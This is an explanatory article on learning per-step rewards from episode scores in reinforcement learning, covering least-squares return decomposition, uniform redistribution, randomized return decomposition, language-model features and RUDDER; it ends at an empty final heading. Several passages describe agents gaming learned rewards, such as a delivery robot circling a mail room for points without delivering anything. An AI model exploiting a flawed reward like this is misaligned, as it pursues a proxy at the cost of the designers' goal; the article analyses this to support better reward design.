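# Learning per-step rewards from episode scores, and how the learned reward can misstate the goal

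## Learning from one score per episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The standard theory assumes that a reward follows every action, but in many real tasks the program makes hundreds or thousands of decisions and then receives one score for the whole attempt. A common remedy is to learn a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the score, and to train the program on those. However, the learned rewards can add up to the right score for every recorded attempt and still encourage the wrong behaviour.

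### A robot on a delivery shift

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. At each step its control program, the *agent*, reads the *state*, which here is the robot's location, the parcels aboard and its battery charge. The agent then picks an *action*, such as driving to another floor, handing over a parcel or returning to the charger. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. One shift is an *episode*, and the record of all its states and actions is the episode's *trajectory*.

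Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each parcel it hands over, loses 3 points each time its battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue it, and earns nothing for any other step. (The rescue penalty comes from a can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard 2018 textbook.) These numbers are *per-step rewards*, each attached to one state and one action. Their sum over the episode is the *return*, so a shift with six deliveries and one rescue has a return of 6 − 3 = 3.

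Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a parcel delivered now. With a factor of 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A robot at the loading dock with a full battery and six parcels aboard is in a high-value state, even though standing there earns nothing. The same robot on the top floor with an almost empty battery is in a low-value state. Most learning algorithms estimate these values and then shift the policy towards actions that lead to better states. This works only if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot could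 not read its battery, it might not be able to tell the two situations apart.

### The credit assignment problem

Without per-step rewards, the robot works for 200 steps and a dispatcher enters a single *episode score* of 3 at the end of the shift. That score could mean three deliveries and no rescue, or six deliveries and one rescue. If the robot did need a rescue, its mistake was probably driving past the charger an hour earlier, not whatever it was doing when the battery died.

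The *credit assignment problem* is working out which decisions produced a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as using a finite amount of experience to learn how much an action influences an outcome. The limit matters because with unlimited shifts the robot could try everything and average the results, but with a limited number it has to tell good decisions from good luck.

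Learning the value of one action from whole-shift scores can take hundreds of shifts. Suppose stopping for a parcel on the fourth floor is worth 1 point, and everything else in a shift makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 5. The obvious way to detect that point is to compare the average score of shifts with the stop to the average of shifts without it. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point takes about 200 shifts of each kind. If the robot had received its reward step by step, the point would have appeared as soon as it handed over the first parcel.

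Averaging whole-episode results in this way is called the Monte Carlo approach. The main alternative, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimated value of each step using the estimate for the next one, so the effect of a late score has to spread backwards through the episode. Delayed rewards make learning harder with both methods. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. For Monte Carlo learning, they showed that the number of states a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially.

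These results concern particular algorithms, but a late score often does contain enough information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They proved that episode totals are statistically no worse than step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the episode, as long as the records cover the individual states and actions well enough. When practitioners see a larger gap, they suspect that the algorithms are the cause.

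An agent that has to gather its own data can do much worse. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed to learn from the final score grows exponentially with *d*, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With per-step rewards, known algorithms solve the same task in roughly *d* squared episodes, as *d* grows. A single final score always gives less information than per-step rewards, but how much this slows learning depends on the task and on what the agent has already seen.

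### Where single scores come from

Drug discovery naturally fits the pattern of one score per episode. In Gummesson Svensson, Engkvist and colleagues (2025), *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration*, a policy writes a molecule as a string of characters. Each action adds one token (a small piece of text) from a set of 34, and the score judges the molecule that the finished string describes. Scoring a string can take far more resources than writing it, since it may require a physics simulation or an expert's time. Their method therefore generates 640 strings at each training step and scores a varied selection of 64. *TSSR* (2026), another work on generating molecules, notes that feedback given only at the end provides little information about the early tokens.

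In clinical trials, a patient's outcome can be observed only after the full course of treatment, as Chen and colleagues note. Even unlimited money could not speed up this feedback.

Sometimes step-by-step feedback is possible in principle, but people cannot or will not provide it. A user may be willing to rate a whole conversation with a chatbot but would soon tire of rating every reply. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, make this point about multi-stage user interfaces, and add that a user who loses patience with the questions may rate the interface lower as a result. They also give the example of a self-driving car, where a human rater might refuse to score every moment of a drive.

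Finished code is the most important case for current language models. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes rewards that come from running a unit test, a small program that checks whether code does its job, on a patch the model has written. The attempt that produces the patch can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Several widely used training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, so a wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter attempts.

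### Learning a reward for each step

Engineers often write the missing per-step rewards by hand, but the record is poor. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites several earlier works in which hand-written rewards led to unwanted behaviour, because the agent found a way to satisfy the formula without achieving its purpose.

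The alternative is to learn the per-step rewards from the scores. The agent runs episodes and stores each trajectory with its score. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, then learns to output a number for each step so that the numbers in an episode add up to its score. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those numbers as if the environment had supplied them. The reward model then also learns from the improved policy's episodes, and the cycle repeats. *Return decomposition* means predicting the score and splitting the prediction into contributions from single steps, while *reward redistribution* means replacing the late reward with rewards spread over the episode. The most direct method is to fit the reward model by least squares. RUDDER instead rewards each step according to how much it changes the predicted score.

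What makes the fitting possible is the *sum assumption*:

R_ep(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here τ is the trajectory, R_ep(τ) is its episode score, T is the number of steps, and r(s, a) is the per-step reward for taking action a in state s. The same function r applies at every step, so each step's contribution depends only on its own state and action.

The sum assumption is a strong restriction that greatly reduces the number of unknowns. If the robot has five actions and a shift lasts 200 steps, there are roughly 10^140 possible sequences of actions, and without any assumption each could have a score unrelated to all the others. With the sum assumption, if the state can take 40 values, there are only 200 unknown numbers, one for each pair of state and action. A single total is not enough to recover the step rewards, as Efroni and colleagues note, but totals from many episodes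 with different mixtures of steps may be.

Efroni and colleagues define the score as the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Ren and colleagues treat this sum as an approximation, suited to quantities that accumulate, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products made in a given time. The delivery robot's parcels and rescues also accumulate. A dispatcher who graded each shift by its longest delay would break the assumption that the score is a sum, because the effect of one delay on the grade would depend on how long the others were.

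The reward model has to match an undiscounted sum, but in Ren and colleagues' set-up the agent then maximises a discounted sum of the learned rewards, so the two objectives differ slightly.

Replacing scores by comparisons does not usually avoid the sum assumption. In 2017 Christiano and others trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and training from human preferences later became a standard way to adapt language models. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ at

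P(τ preferred to τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(τ′) − r(τ)))

If the two totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as r(τ) increases relative to the other total. Here r(τ) is again the sum of per-step rewards along the trajectory. Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use this fact to extend their results from scores to comparisons.

### From the goal to the policy

The whole procedure forms a chain:

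intended goal → episode score → learned per-step reward → policy

An error can enter at every arrow.

People choose the score, and they can choose badly. Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when this loses the game. In one of their exercises, a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discount. Every escape has the same return, however long it takes, so training doesn't teach the robot to escape faster. The dispatcher could make a similar mistake by counting parcels handed over, because a robot that left them all with the receptionist would get full marks.

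A training algorithm may also fail to find a good policy even when the learned reward is good. Another problem is that, as Ren and colleagues point out, some learned rewards fit the scores but are nearly useless as guidance. For example, if the robot's last state included a tally of the day's deliveries and rescues, a reward model could assign the entire score to the last step. It would fit the scores perfectly, but the agent would still get no feedback until the end of the episode.

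A good fit to the scores tests only the middle arrow, from score to per-step reward, and the test is weaker than it looks. Suppose that in every recorded shift the robot visited the mail room exactly once for each parcel it delivered, and its battery never ran flat. A reward of 1 for each hand-over would then reproduce all the scores, but so would a reward of 1 for each visit to the mail room. A robot trained on the second reward will go in and out of the mail room repeatedly without delivering anything, while its learned return climbs. Jia and colleagues describe the general problem. Fitting the scores makes the error small on trajectories from the policy that collected the data. But the error that matters is the one on trajectories from the new policy, which training on the learned reward has pushed towards different behaviour.

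## Fitting a per-step reward by regression

The simplest way to get per-step rewards from episode scores is least-squares regression. It follows the cycle already described: the agent collects episodes, the reward model learns from their scores, the policy trains on the model's outputs, and the cycle repeats. To fit the model, the training program draws some stored episodes, adds up the model's outputs over each one, and adjusts the model to shrink the squared gap between that total and the recorded score. In symbols, it minimises this loss:

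L_RD(θ) = E_τ [ ( R_ep(τ) − Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) )² ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) is its output at step t, Σₜ adds the outputs over the episode, and E_τ is the average over the stored episodes. (RD is short for return decomposition.)

At first, the updates do not distinguish good steps from bad ones. For the shift with six hand-overs and one rescue, an untrained model that outputs 0 for every step predicts a total 3 below the score. Every output counts equally towards the total, so the loss pushes all 200 outputs up by the same amount, including the one for the rescue.

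The outputs for good and bad steps diverge only because the same steps appear in different shifts. A shift with a rescue scores 3 points less than an otherwise identical shift without one. After enough shifts, the only way to make the summed outputs match every score may be to give a hand-over 1 and a rescue −3.

If there are few enough states and actions to list, fitting the per-step rewards is standard linear regression. Each shift becomes a row of counts, such as the number of hand-overs and the number of visits to the charger, and the unknown rewards are the coefficients. Efroni and colleagues analysed this version with a small penalty on large coefficients and proved bounds on how much score the agent loses while it learns.

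In the earlier mail-room example, the columns for mail-room visits and hand-overs are identical, so no regression can separate the two. With the small penalty on large coefficients, the regression gives each about half a point.

### One label for a thousand steps

Even without identical columns, the scores are usually far too few to determine the rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed", which in mathematics means that it lacks a single, stable solution. A reward can therefore fit the scores and still, in their words, "serve little functionality to guide the policy learning".

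Their experiments illustrate the imbalance. They store up to a million steps from episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, so if every episode runs to full length, a million steps come with only 1,000 scores. For a simulated running robot whose state and action together contain 23 numbers, a network of the size they use has about 72,000 parameters. A network that large could assign each recorded episode's entire score to a single step with some distinctive detail, such as the exact angle of a knee at step 12. It would then fit the recorded scores perfectly, but the rewards it gave in new episodes would be useless.

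The loss also takes a lot of computation. Evaluating it on a single score requires the model's output for all 1,000 steps of the episode, whereas a typical training batch contains only 256 steps. An episode of the Atari game Pong can last more than 20,000 steps.

### Spreading the score evenly

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid regression altogether. Their method, *uniform redistribution*, gives every step in an episode an equal share of the score. A state and action that occur in several episodes receive the average:

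r_g(s, a) = average of R_ep(τ) over the recorded episodes that contain (s, a)

This leaves out a division by the number of steps, which doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. In practice, the method rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1. For robots with continuous movements, where the same state rarely recurs, each stored step takes the rescaled score of its own episode, so no reward model needs training. The value function then does the averaging, since a neural network tends to give similar states similar values.

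Gangwani and colleagues work through a task with two decisions, first A or B and then C or D. The sequence A, D scores 3 and the other three sequences score 1. If the agent has tried all four equally often, A and D each get a guidance reward of 2, and B and C each get 1. An agent that maximises these rewards picks A and then D, the highest-scoring sequence. The rewards for A and D grow as the policy improves and chooses them more often. If 70% of the recorded episodes are A, D and the rest are evenly split, A and D each get 2.75, while B and C stay at 1.

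However, uniform redistribution sets each step's reward from that step's average alone, so steps that appear in good episodes get high rewards whether or not they helped. Suppose the delivery robot recharges only on busy days, when there are enough parcels to drain its battery. Busy days have high scores, so recharging gets a high reward, and the robot may learn to recharge with a full battery. Least squares can avoid this mistake if the number of deliveries varies enough among days with the same amount of recharging, because it estimates the reward for one step while holding the others fixed.

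The authors warn that if the data-collecting policy gets stuck in one region, "deceptive" guidance rewards may trap the learning agent there too. They did not see this in their experiments, but they have no proof that the method converges on a good policy, only an analogy with an older optimisation method that repeatedly samples policies and keeps the best ones.

Although crude, uniform redistribution worked very well on simulated robots. Gangwani and colleagues used MuJoCo, a physics simulator with several standard locomotion tasks, and withheld all reward until the last step. With the delayed rewards alone, a standard algorithm scored an average of 235 on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, and −123 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. With uniform redistribution, the same algorithm scored 2,981 and 6,844. On the tasks where they could compare the two, uniform redistribution also led to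 faster learning than a large neural network fitted to predict the score.

I suspect locomotion is an unusually kind setting for this method.

 

In these tasks, neighbouring steps tend to earn similar rewards, so an even split is not far from the truth. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) measured the correlation between true rewards at consecutive steps. It was 0.92 for Hopper and 0.88 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but only 0.54 for HalfCheetah and 0.01 for Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target.

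### Randomized return decomposition

Ren and colleagues looked for a method between these two extremes. Their *randomized return decomposition* (RRD) keeps the regression but estimates each episode's total from a random subset of its steps. It picks K of the T steps, adds up the model's outputs for them, and multiplies by T/K. With T = 1,000 and K = 64, it adds up 64 outputs and multiplies by 15.625. The loss becomes

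L_Rand(θ) = E_τ E_I [ ( R_ep(τ) − (T/K) Σ_{t in I} r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) )² ]

where I is the random subset and E_I is the average over all subsets of size K.

The subset gives the right total on average, so this might look like a cheap approximation to the plain loss. In fact it is a different loss. Ren and colleagues prove that

L_Rand(θ) = L_RD(θ) + E_τ [ T² · Var(r_θ) · (1/K)(1 − (K−1)/(T−1)) ]

where Var(r_θ) is the variance of the model's outputs within one episode. The second term is a penalty on rewards that differ from step to step.

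To prove this, let R be the score, S the sum of all the outputs, and Ŝ the estimate of S from the subset. Then R − Ŝ equals (R − S) + (S − Ŝ). Squaring it gives (R − S)², which is the plain loss, plus (S − Ŝ)² and the cross term 2(R − S)(S − Ŝ). The cross term averages to zero because Ŝ equals S on average. The average of (S − Ŝ)² is the variance of an estimate from K items drawn without replacement, and the standard formula for that variance gives the penalty.

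A four-step episode with a score of 4 illustrates the penalty. The rewards (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both add up to 4, so the plain loss is zero for each. With K = 2, half of the subsets include the 4 and give an estimate of 8, while the other half give 0. The error is 4 either way, so the first set has a loss of 16. The second set always gives an estimate of 4 and has a loss of zero.

The last factor in the theorem sets the weight of the penalty. For T = 1,000:

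- At K = 1, the weight is 1.
- At K = 64, it is (1/64)(1 − 63/999), or about 0.0146.
- At K = 1,000, it is 0, and the loss is the plain one.

With K = 64, the weight is only 0.0146, but the theorem multiplies it by T², which is a million. A standard deviation of 1 point among the outputs within an episode therefore adds as much to the loss as a 121-point error in predicting the score.

At K = 1, the method becomes uniform redistribution. The model has to predict the whole score from a single step, so the loss for one step is (R_ep(τ) − T · r_θ(s, a))². If all episodes have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the best output for a step is the average of R_ep(τ)/T over the episodes that contain it. This is Gangwani and colleagues' guidance reward divided by T. K therefore sets where the method falls between an even split and unrestricted regression.

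### The experiments

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 runs per method. The agent received no reward until the last step, when it received the sum of the usual per-step rewards. The assumption that an episode's score is the sum of its per-step rewards therefore held exactly, which favours any regression method.

Ren and colleagues compared RRD at K = 64 with four earlier methods: uniform redistribution, RUDDER, GASIL and LIRPG. GASIL rewards an agent for imitating its own best episodes, and LIRPG learns an additional reward by estimating how changes to it would affect the real score. RRD generally learned faster and ended with better policies than all four. Gangwani and colleagues had tuned uniform redistribution differently, so Ren and colleagues also ran it with RRD's settings, and it still did not do better overall.

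A variant of RRD removes the penalty by estimating the variance from the same random subset and subtracting it. On average, it therefore minimises the plain loss, which measures only how well the learned rewards match the episode scores. In most of the tasks, this variant learned more slowly than ordinary RRD and produced worse policies.

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations. The penalty may rule out jagged rewards that fit the scores by accident, or it may make training more stable by reducing random variation in the model's updates. The comparison does not distinguish between them, because subtracting a noisy estimate of the variance itself adds noise.

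They also varied K, trying 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Relatively large values generally did better, but going beyond 64 brought a clear benefit only on HalfCheetah, where episodes are the longest on average because they never end early. Every run used 256 steps per batch, so a batch covers only two episodes at K = 128 but can cover 256 at K = 1. The results therefore reflect both a weaker penalty and fewer scores per update as K increases.

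Ren and colleagues infer from the better policies that the smoothed reward is closer to the real objective. They also plot RRD's learned reward at each step against how far the robot moved forward, and find a strong correlation. This is encouraging, but a reward can rise with forward motion and still misstate the rest of the objective, such as the penalty for using too much force.

### When one step matters

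A penalty on uneven rewards suits a task where a robot earns a little reward with every stride, but is much less suitable when a single step determines the whole episode's score.

Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Half the episodes score 100 because the agent pressed a hidden switch once, and the other half score 0. Apart from the switch press, the steps in both halves look alike. The correct reward is 100 for pressing the switch and 0 for everything else, which gives a plain loss of zero.

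With K = 64, the penalty for the correct reward is 146,250 in each successful episode. A model that outputs 0 everywhere has a loss of 10,000 in each of those episodes, so the correct reward is almost 15 times worse by the measure that RRD minimises.

Minimising the loss exactly gives these rewards:

| Steps sampled (K) | Reward for pressing the switch | Reward for any other step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
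| 64 | 3.35 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Pressing the switch gets the highest reward of any step at every K. If episodes have a fixed length, the best policy still presses it, although other errors can more easily obscure a bonus of about 3 points than one of 100. The risk is greater when the agent can influence episode length. At K = 64, 70 ordinary steps are worth more than the bonus for pressing the switch, so an agent would get more reward by leaving the switch alone if that prolonged the episode by 70 steps.

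If the state instead records that the switch is on, the model can reduce its loss by spreading the reward over all the later steps. This encourages the agent to press the switch early, but also rewards it for wasting time afterwards.

Ren and colleagues' Atari experiments suggest that the penalty is often tolerable in practice. The penalty is heavy in these games because most frames earn no points and RRD sampled only 32 steps from very long episodes. Even so, RRD beat all the baselines in three of four games, with five runs each. Uniform redistribution did best in the fourth, Road Runner, possibly because it doesn't need to train a reward model on images.

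### Features from a language model

Newer methods use RRD as a baseline. Xiao and Jiao's likelihood-based method, which includes the squared loss as a special case, generally outperformed RRD on six tasks. *Diaster*, another successor, splits an episode in two and divides the score between the parts. A bigger change is to bring in outside knowledge about which parts of the state matter.

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gets this knowledge from a language model. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of the numbers in the state. GPT-4o writes five candidate programs that compute relevant features, then combines them into one. LaRe runs the combined program on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works. Without this check, at most 40% of the programs ran on the four tasks for which the paper reports this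 figure.

A small neural network then learns to turn the features into a per-step reward, using the same least-squares loss as before. In one task, a humanoid robot has to stand up from the floor. Its state contains 376 numbers, which the programs reduce to five or six features on average, such as torso height and the force on the joints.

Qu and colleagues explain the benefit with a room that has a hidden door button and an easily reached light switch. Early in training, the agent usually turns on the light before it happens to open the door, so most successful episodes include turning on the light, and regression tends to reward it. If the features leave out the light, regression cannot reward turning it on. Similarly, if the features left out the mail room, the delivery robot could not earn points there.

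The gain in accuracy was large. Qu and colleagues measured the average gap between the learned and true reward at each step:

| Task | LaRe | Plain least squares | RRD without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.7 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

For comparison, the HalfCheetah agent that scored 6,844 in Gangwani and colleagues' experiments earned about 7 points per step, so plain regression was off by more than a good agent's reward for a typical step. The table has no figures for RRD with its penalty, so it doesn't show whether smoothing brings the learned reward closer to the true reward.

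LaRe also produced better policies than plain least squares, uniform redistribution, both versions of RRD and Diaster on four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. On some tasks, its policies outperformed those trained on the true per-step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to features such as stability, which the true reward does not measure directly.

Some of LaRe's advantage comes from the task descriptions that people write for GPT-4o. The description of the stand-up task, for instance, includes an instruction to avoid excessive force, which the true reward also penalises. GPT-4o may also have seen these popular benchmarks in training. To test for that, Qu and colleagues invented a task in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the other methods and roughly matched training on true per-step rewards.

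The features can also leave out something important. Qu and colleagues prove a better bound on the score lost during learning than the one for regression on raw states, but they assume that the true reward depends only on the features. If the features from GPT-4o left out the robot's battery, the reward model could not learn to penalise a rescue properly, however many shifts were recorded.

A language model could instead write the whole reward function, with no regression. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, this did worse than LaRe, and they suggest that the language model may combine sensible features in the wrong way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied four methods in which a language model writes a reward and revises it based on training results. The study measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores scale and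 some other differences that do not affect the best policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three of the methods, about 0.3 for the fourth, and 0.65 for random rewards.

Five rounds of revision improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. These methods do not fit episode scores, but the result is a reason to doubt Ren and colleagues' inference, because a better policy is weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is more accurate.

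### Crediting steps without a regression

Other recent methods tie the learned rewards less closely to the score, or replace the fitting. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the score. It then derives step rewards from the network's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different steps. These rewards do not have to add up to the score or any other set total.

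*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model to read the finished episode and name the earlier events that explain the outcome. A program then divides the score among these events, using weights from the language model. It can repeat the process, passing part of an event's share back to whatever made that event possible. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, one episode scored 4 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round credited only those three achievements. The second also credited placing a table and making a pickaxe, without which the agent could not have collected the stone.

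This approach did best where a few events decide the score. In Crafter, it scored slightly higher than LaRe when episodes were limited to 150 steps, and about twice as high when the limit was 1,000. In WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, all the methods solved the easy version. On the harder version, which needs a longer chain of combinations, this approach came close to the result from crediting the true recipe steps, while LaRe barely learned. Corcoll and colleagues did not test RRD, so the effect of its penalty on such tasks remains unmeasured. Results on recorded video recommendations were mixed, and LaRe gained more on ranking measures.

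The redistributed rewards add up to the original score by construction, even if the language model credited the wrong events, so the total can't be used to check the explanation.

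## Redistributing the score by changes in its prediction

Least-squares regression fits one fixed reward for each state and action. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses a neural network to predict the final score at every step of an episode. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. If taking a key makes success much more likely, the agent gets most of its reward when it takes the key, rather than hundreds of steps later when it reaches the treasure.

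Unlike plain regression, RUDDER also guarantees that if the agent maximises the undiscounted total, the policies that earn the most redistributed reward are exactly those that earn the highest score. This guarantee depends on a correction at the end of each episode.

### From predictions to rewards

ml-jku's *Blog post to RUDDER*, an introduction from the Austrian research group behind the method, uses a game in which an agent has to take a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Suppose the score is 1 for reaching the treasure and 0 otherwise, so the predicted score is the probability of success. A successful episode might go like this:

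| Step | Event | Predicted score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent enters the first room | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | It walks towards the key | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | It takes the key | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | It opens the door | 0.9 | 0 |
| End | It reaches the treasure and scores 1 | | 0.1 |

The first reward equals the first prediction because there is no earlier one to subtract. Opening the door earns nothing, even though the agent can't succeed without it, because the prediction after step 3 already reflects that an agent with the key will open the door.

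The four step rewards add up to 0.9, which is the last prediction. The closing correction is the true score minus the last prediction, or 0.1, and it brings the total to 1. In general, if g_t is the prediction after step t, the rewards are

r₁ = g₁, r_t = g_t − g_{t−1} for later steps, and a correction of R_ep(τ) − g_T

Adding these terms up cancels every prediction and leaves only the score R_ep(τ). If the agent had failed after the same four steps, the correction would have been −0.9. If the prediction of 0.9 is accurate, nine in ten such episodes succeed, so the correction averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

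The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In the treasure game, the chance of success changes only at a few events. A network without memory would have to infer from every frame whether the agent holds the key, and each small error would become a false reward. An LSTM can store the event once and keep its prediction steady until the next event.

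The predictions can be useful before they are accurate. In one test task, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER succeeded while the LSTM's errors were still too large for it to serve as a value function. Successive predictions tend to share errors because they rely on the same memory, so subtracting one from the next removes much of the error.

### Why the best policies stay the same

Two reward schemes are *return-equivalent* if every policy has the same expected total under both. They are *strictly return-equivalent* if the expected total is also the same for every individual episode. RUDDER's rewards, including the correction, always add up to the episode score, so they are strictly return-equivalent to the original rewards.

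Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that strictly return-equivalent schemes have the same optimal policies. Changing the rewards does not change how the environment responds to actions, so a given policy produces each trajectory with the same probability as before. The policy's expected total is the sum, over all trajectories, of that probability times the trajectory's total. If each trajectory has the same total under both schemes, each policy has the same expected total, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

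This theorem holds however inaccurate the predictor is. If the network always output 0, the correction would be the entire score, and the agent would again have a single reward at the end. If it output random numbers, the rewards would still add up to the score. Return-equivalence therefore keeps the goal the same, but it doesn't make learning any faster, and training can still settle on an inferior policy.

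### Removing the delay

An agent learns faster when it receives the reward at the step that changes how much reward it can expect. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. ml-jku compares this to a ledger of the reward the agent can expect. Whenever the expected amount changes, the agent receives the difference at once, and the ledger returns to zero.

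Their second theorem states that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step after the first is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here q(s, a) is the *action value*, the expected final score if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. A perfect predictor would output these values, so the changes in its predictions would be the optimal rewards.

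With an optimal redistribution, the agent can compare the actions available in a state without looking ahead, by averaging the immediate rewards that followed each one. A third theorem shows that this average equals the action value minus an amount that depends only on the state. Because the same amount is subtracted for every action in that state, the subtraction doesn't change which action is best.

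These rewards depend on the policy. In the example, the reward for taking the key is 0.7 because the current policy usually goes on to reach the treasure. If the policy reached the key just as often but then wandered at random and succeeded only 25% of the time, the prediction before the key would fall from 0.2 to about 0.06, and the reward for taking the key would be about 0.19. As the policy improves, the network has to learn new predictions. Until it does, the rewards reflect what an older policy would have achieved.

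They also depend on two successive steps, which a reward of the form r(s, a) cannot do. Suppose one corridor leads to the key half the time and another leads there 90% of the time. Otherwise, each leads to a dead end. An agent with the key always succeeds, and one in the dead end always fails. For the expected later reward to be zero in both corridors, a fixed reward k for reaching the key and d for the dead end would have to satisfy

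0.5k + 0.5d = 0 and 0.9k + 0.1d = 0

The only solution is k = d = 0, which gives no reward for either outcome. RUDDER's rewards avoid this problem because they depend on which corridor the agent came from. An agent from the first corridor gets 0.5 for reaching the key or −0.5 for the dead end, and an agent from the second gets 0.1 or −0.9. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the rewards for each corridor average to zero.

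### What the correction protects

The mail-room robot's learned reward was 1 point for each visit to the mail room, which reproduced every recorded score. Suppose the trained robot visits 20 times and delivers nothing. Its learned return is 20, but its score is 0. RUDDER's correction would add −20 at the end of the shift, bringing the total to 0 to match the score.

The regression methods in the previous section train the policy on the reward model's output alone, with no correction, so the theorem does not apply to them.

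A designer could add the same correction to a regression method, since the proof does not depend on where the step rewards come from. However, the agent could then train only on episodes that have a real score. The correction is also a delayed reward wherever the reward model is wrong, so the robot that receives −20 after 200 steps still has to learn which of those steps were to blame.

The guarantee also assumes no discounting. Suppose a faulty prediction gives the agent 1 point now and the correction takes it back 200 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correction counts for only −0.13, so the agent has a net gain of 0.87 and may learn to seek out the faulty prediction.

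A learner that uses only immediate rewards has the same weakness. In the simplest form of RUDDER, the agent averages the immediate reward for each action and ignores later rewards, assuming they average zero. The correction then does not influence earlier actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe versions that estimate future reward and take it into account.

Their own Atari agents trained on the changes in prediction without the correction, so training did not have to wait for a game to finish. As a partial safeguard, they blended the training signal from these rewards with the signal from the game's original rewards. The redistributed part had full weight if the final prediction was perfect and no weight if it was off by 2 or more on a scale from −10 to 10. This keeps bad predictions out of training but does not restore the true total in every episode, so the theorem does not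 cover these agents.

### Explaining away and spurious rewards

The standard theory requires each reward to depend only on the current state and action. If the only reward is a total at the end, the last state must therefore contain a record of everything that counted towards it, such as the delivery robot's tally of deliveries and rescues.

A network trained to predict the score can then do so from the last state alone, without using the actions that earned it. Its prediction hardly changes until the final step, so that step gets almost all the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem, because the last state accounts for the score so well that the earlier actions seem to add nothing to the prediction.

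They remedy this by giving the network the changes between successive states instead of the states themselves. Every later state shows that the agent holds the key, but the change from not holding it to holding it appears only once, so the network has to store that change when it happens. The theory assumes that the changes are statistically independent, so that no later change reveals an earlier one. Real tasks can easily break this assumption. In the treasure game, for example, the door's opening reveals that the agent had already taken the key.

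For Atari, the input combined the current frame with the difference between two frames, so it still contained some information about the past. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also trained the network to predict the score throughout the game, giving these predictions less weight than the final one, to encourage it to store important events early.

They also warn about *spurious rewards*. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5 but the prediction drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, the agent receives 0.1 for one irrelevant step and −0.1 for another. These rewards cancel over the episode but still add noise to training. If the prediction reliably rises after some harmless action, the policy can learn to repeat that action, especially when the offsetting negative reward comes much later or the agent discounts it.

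### Artificial tasks and Atari games

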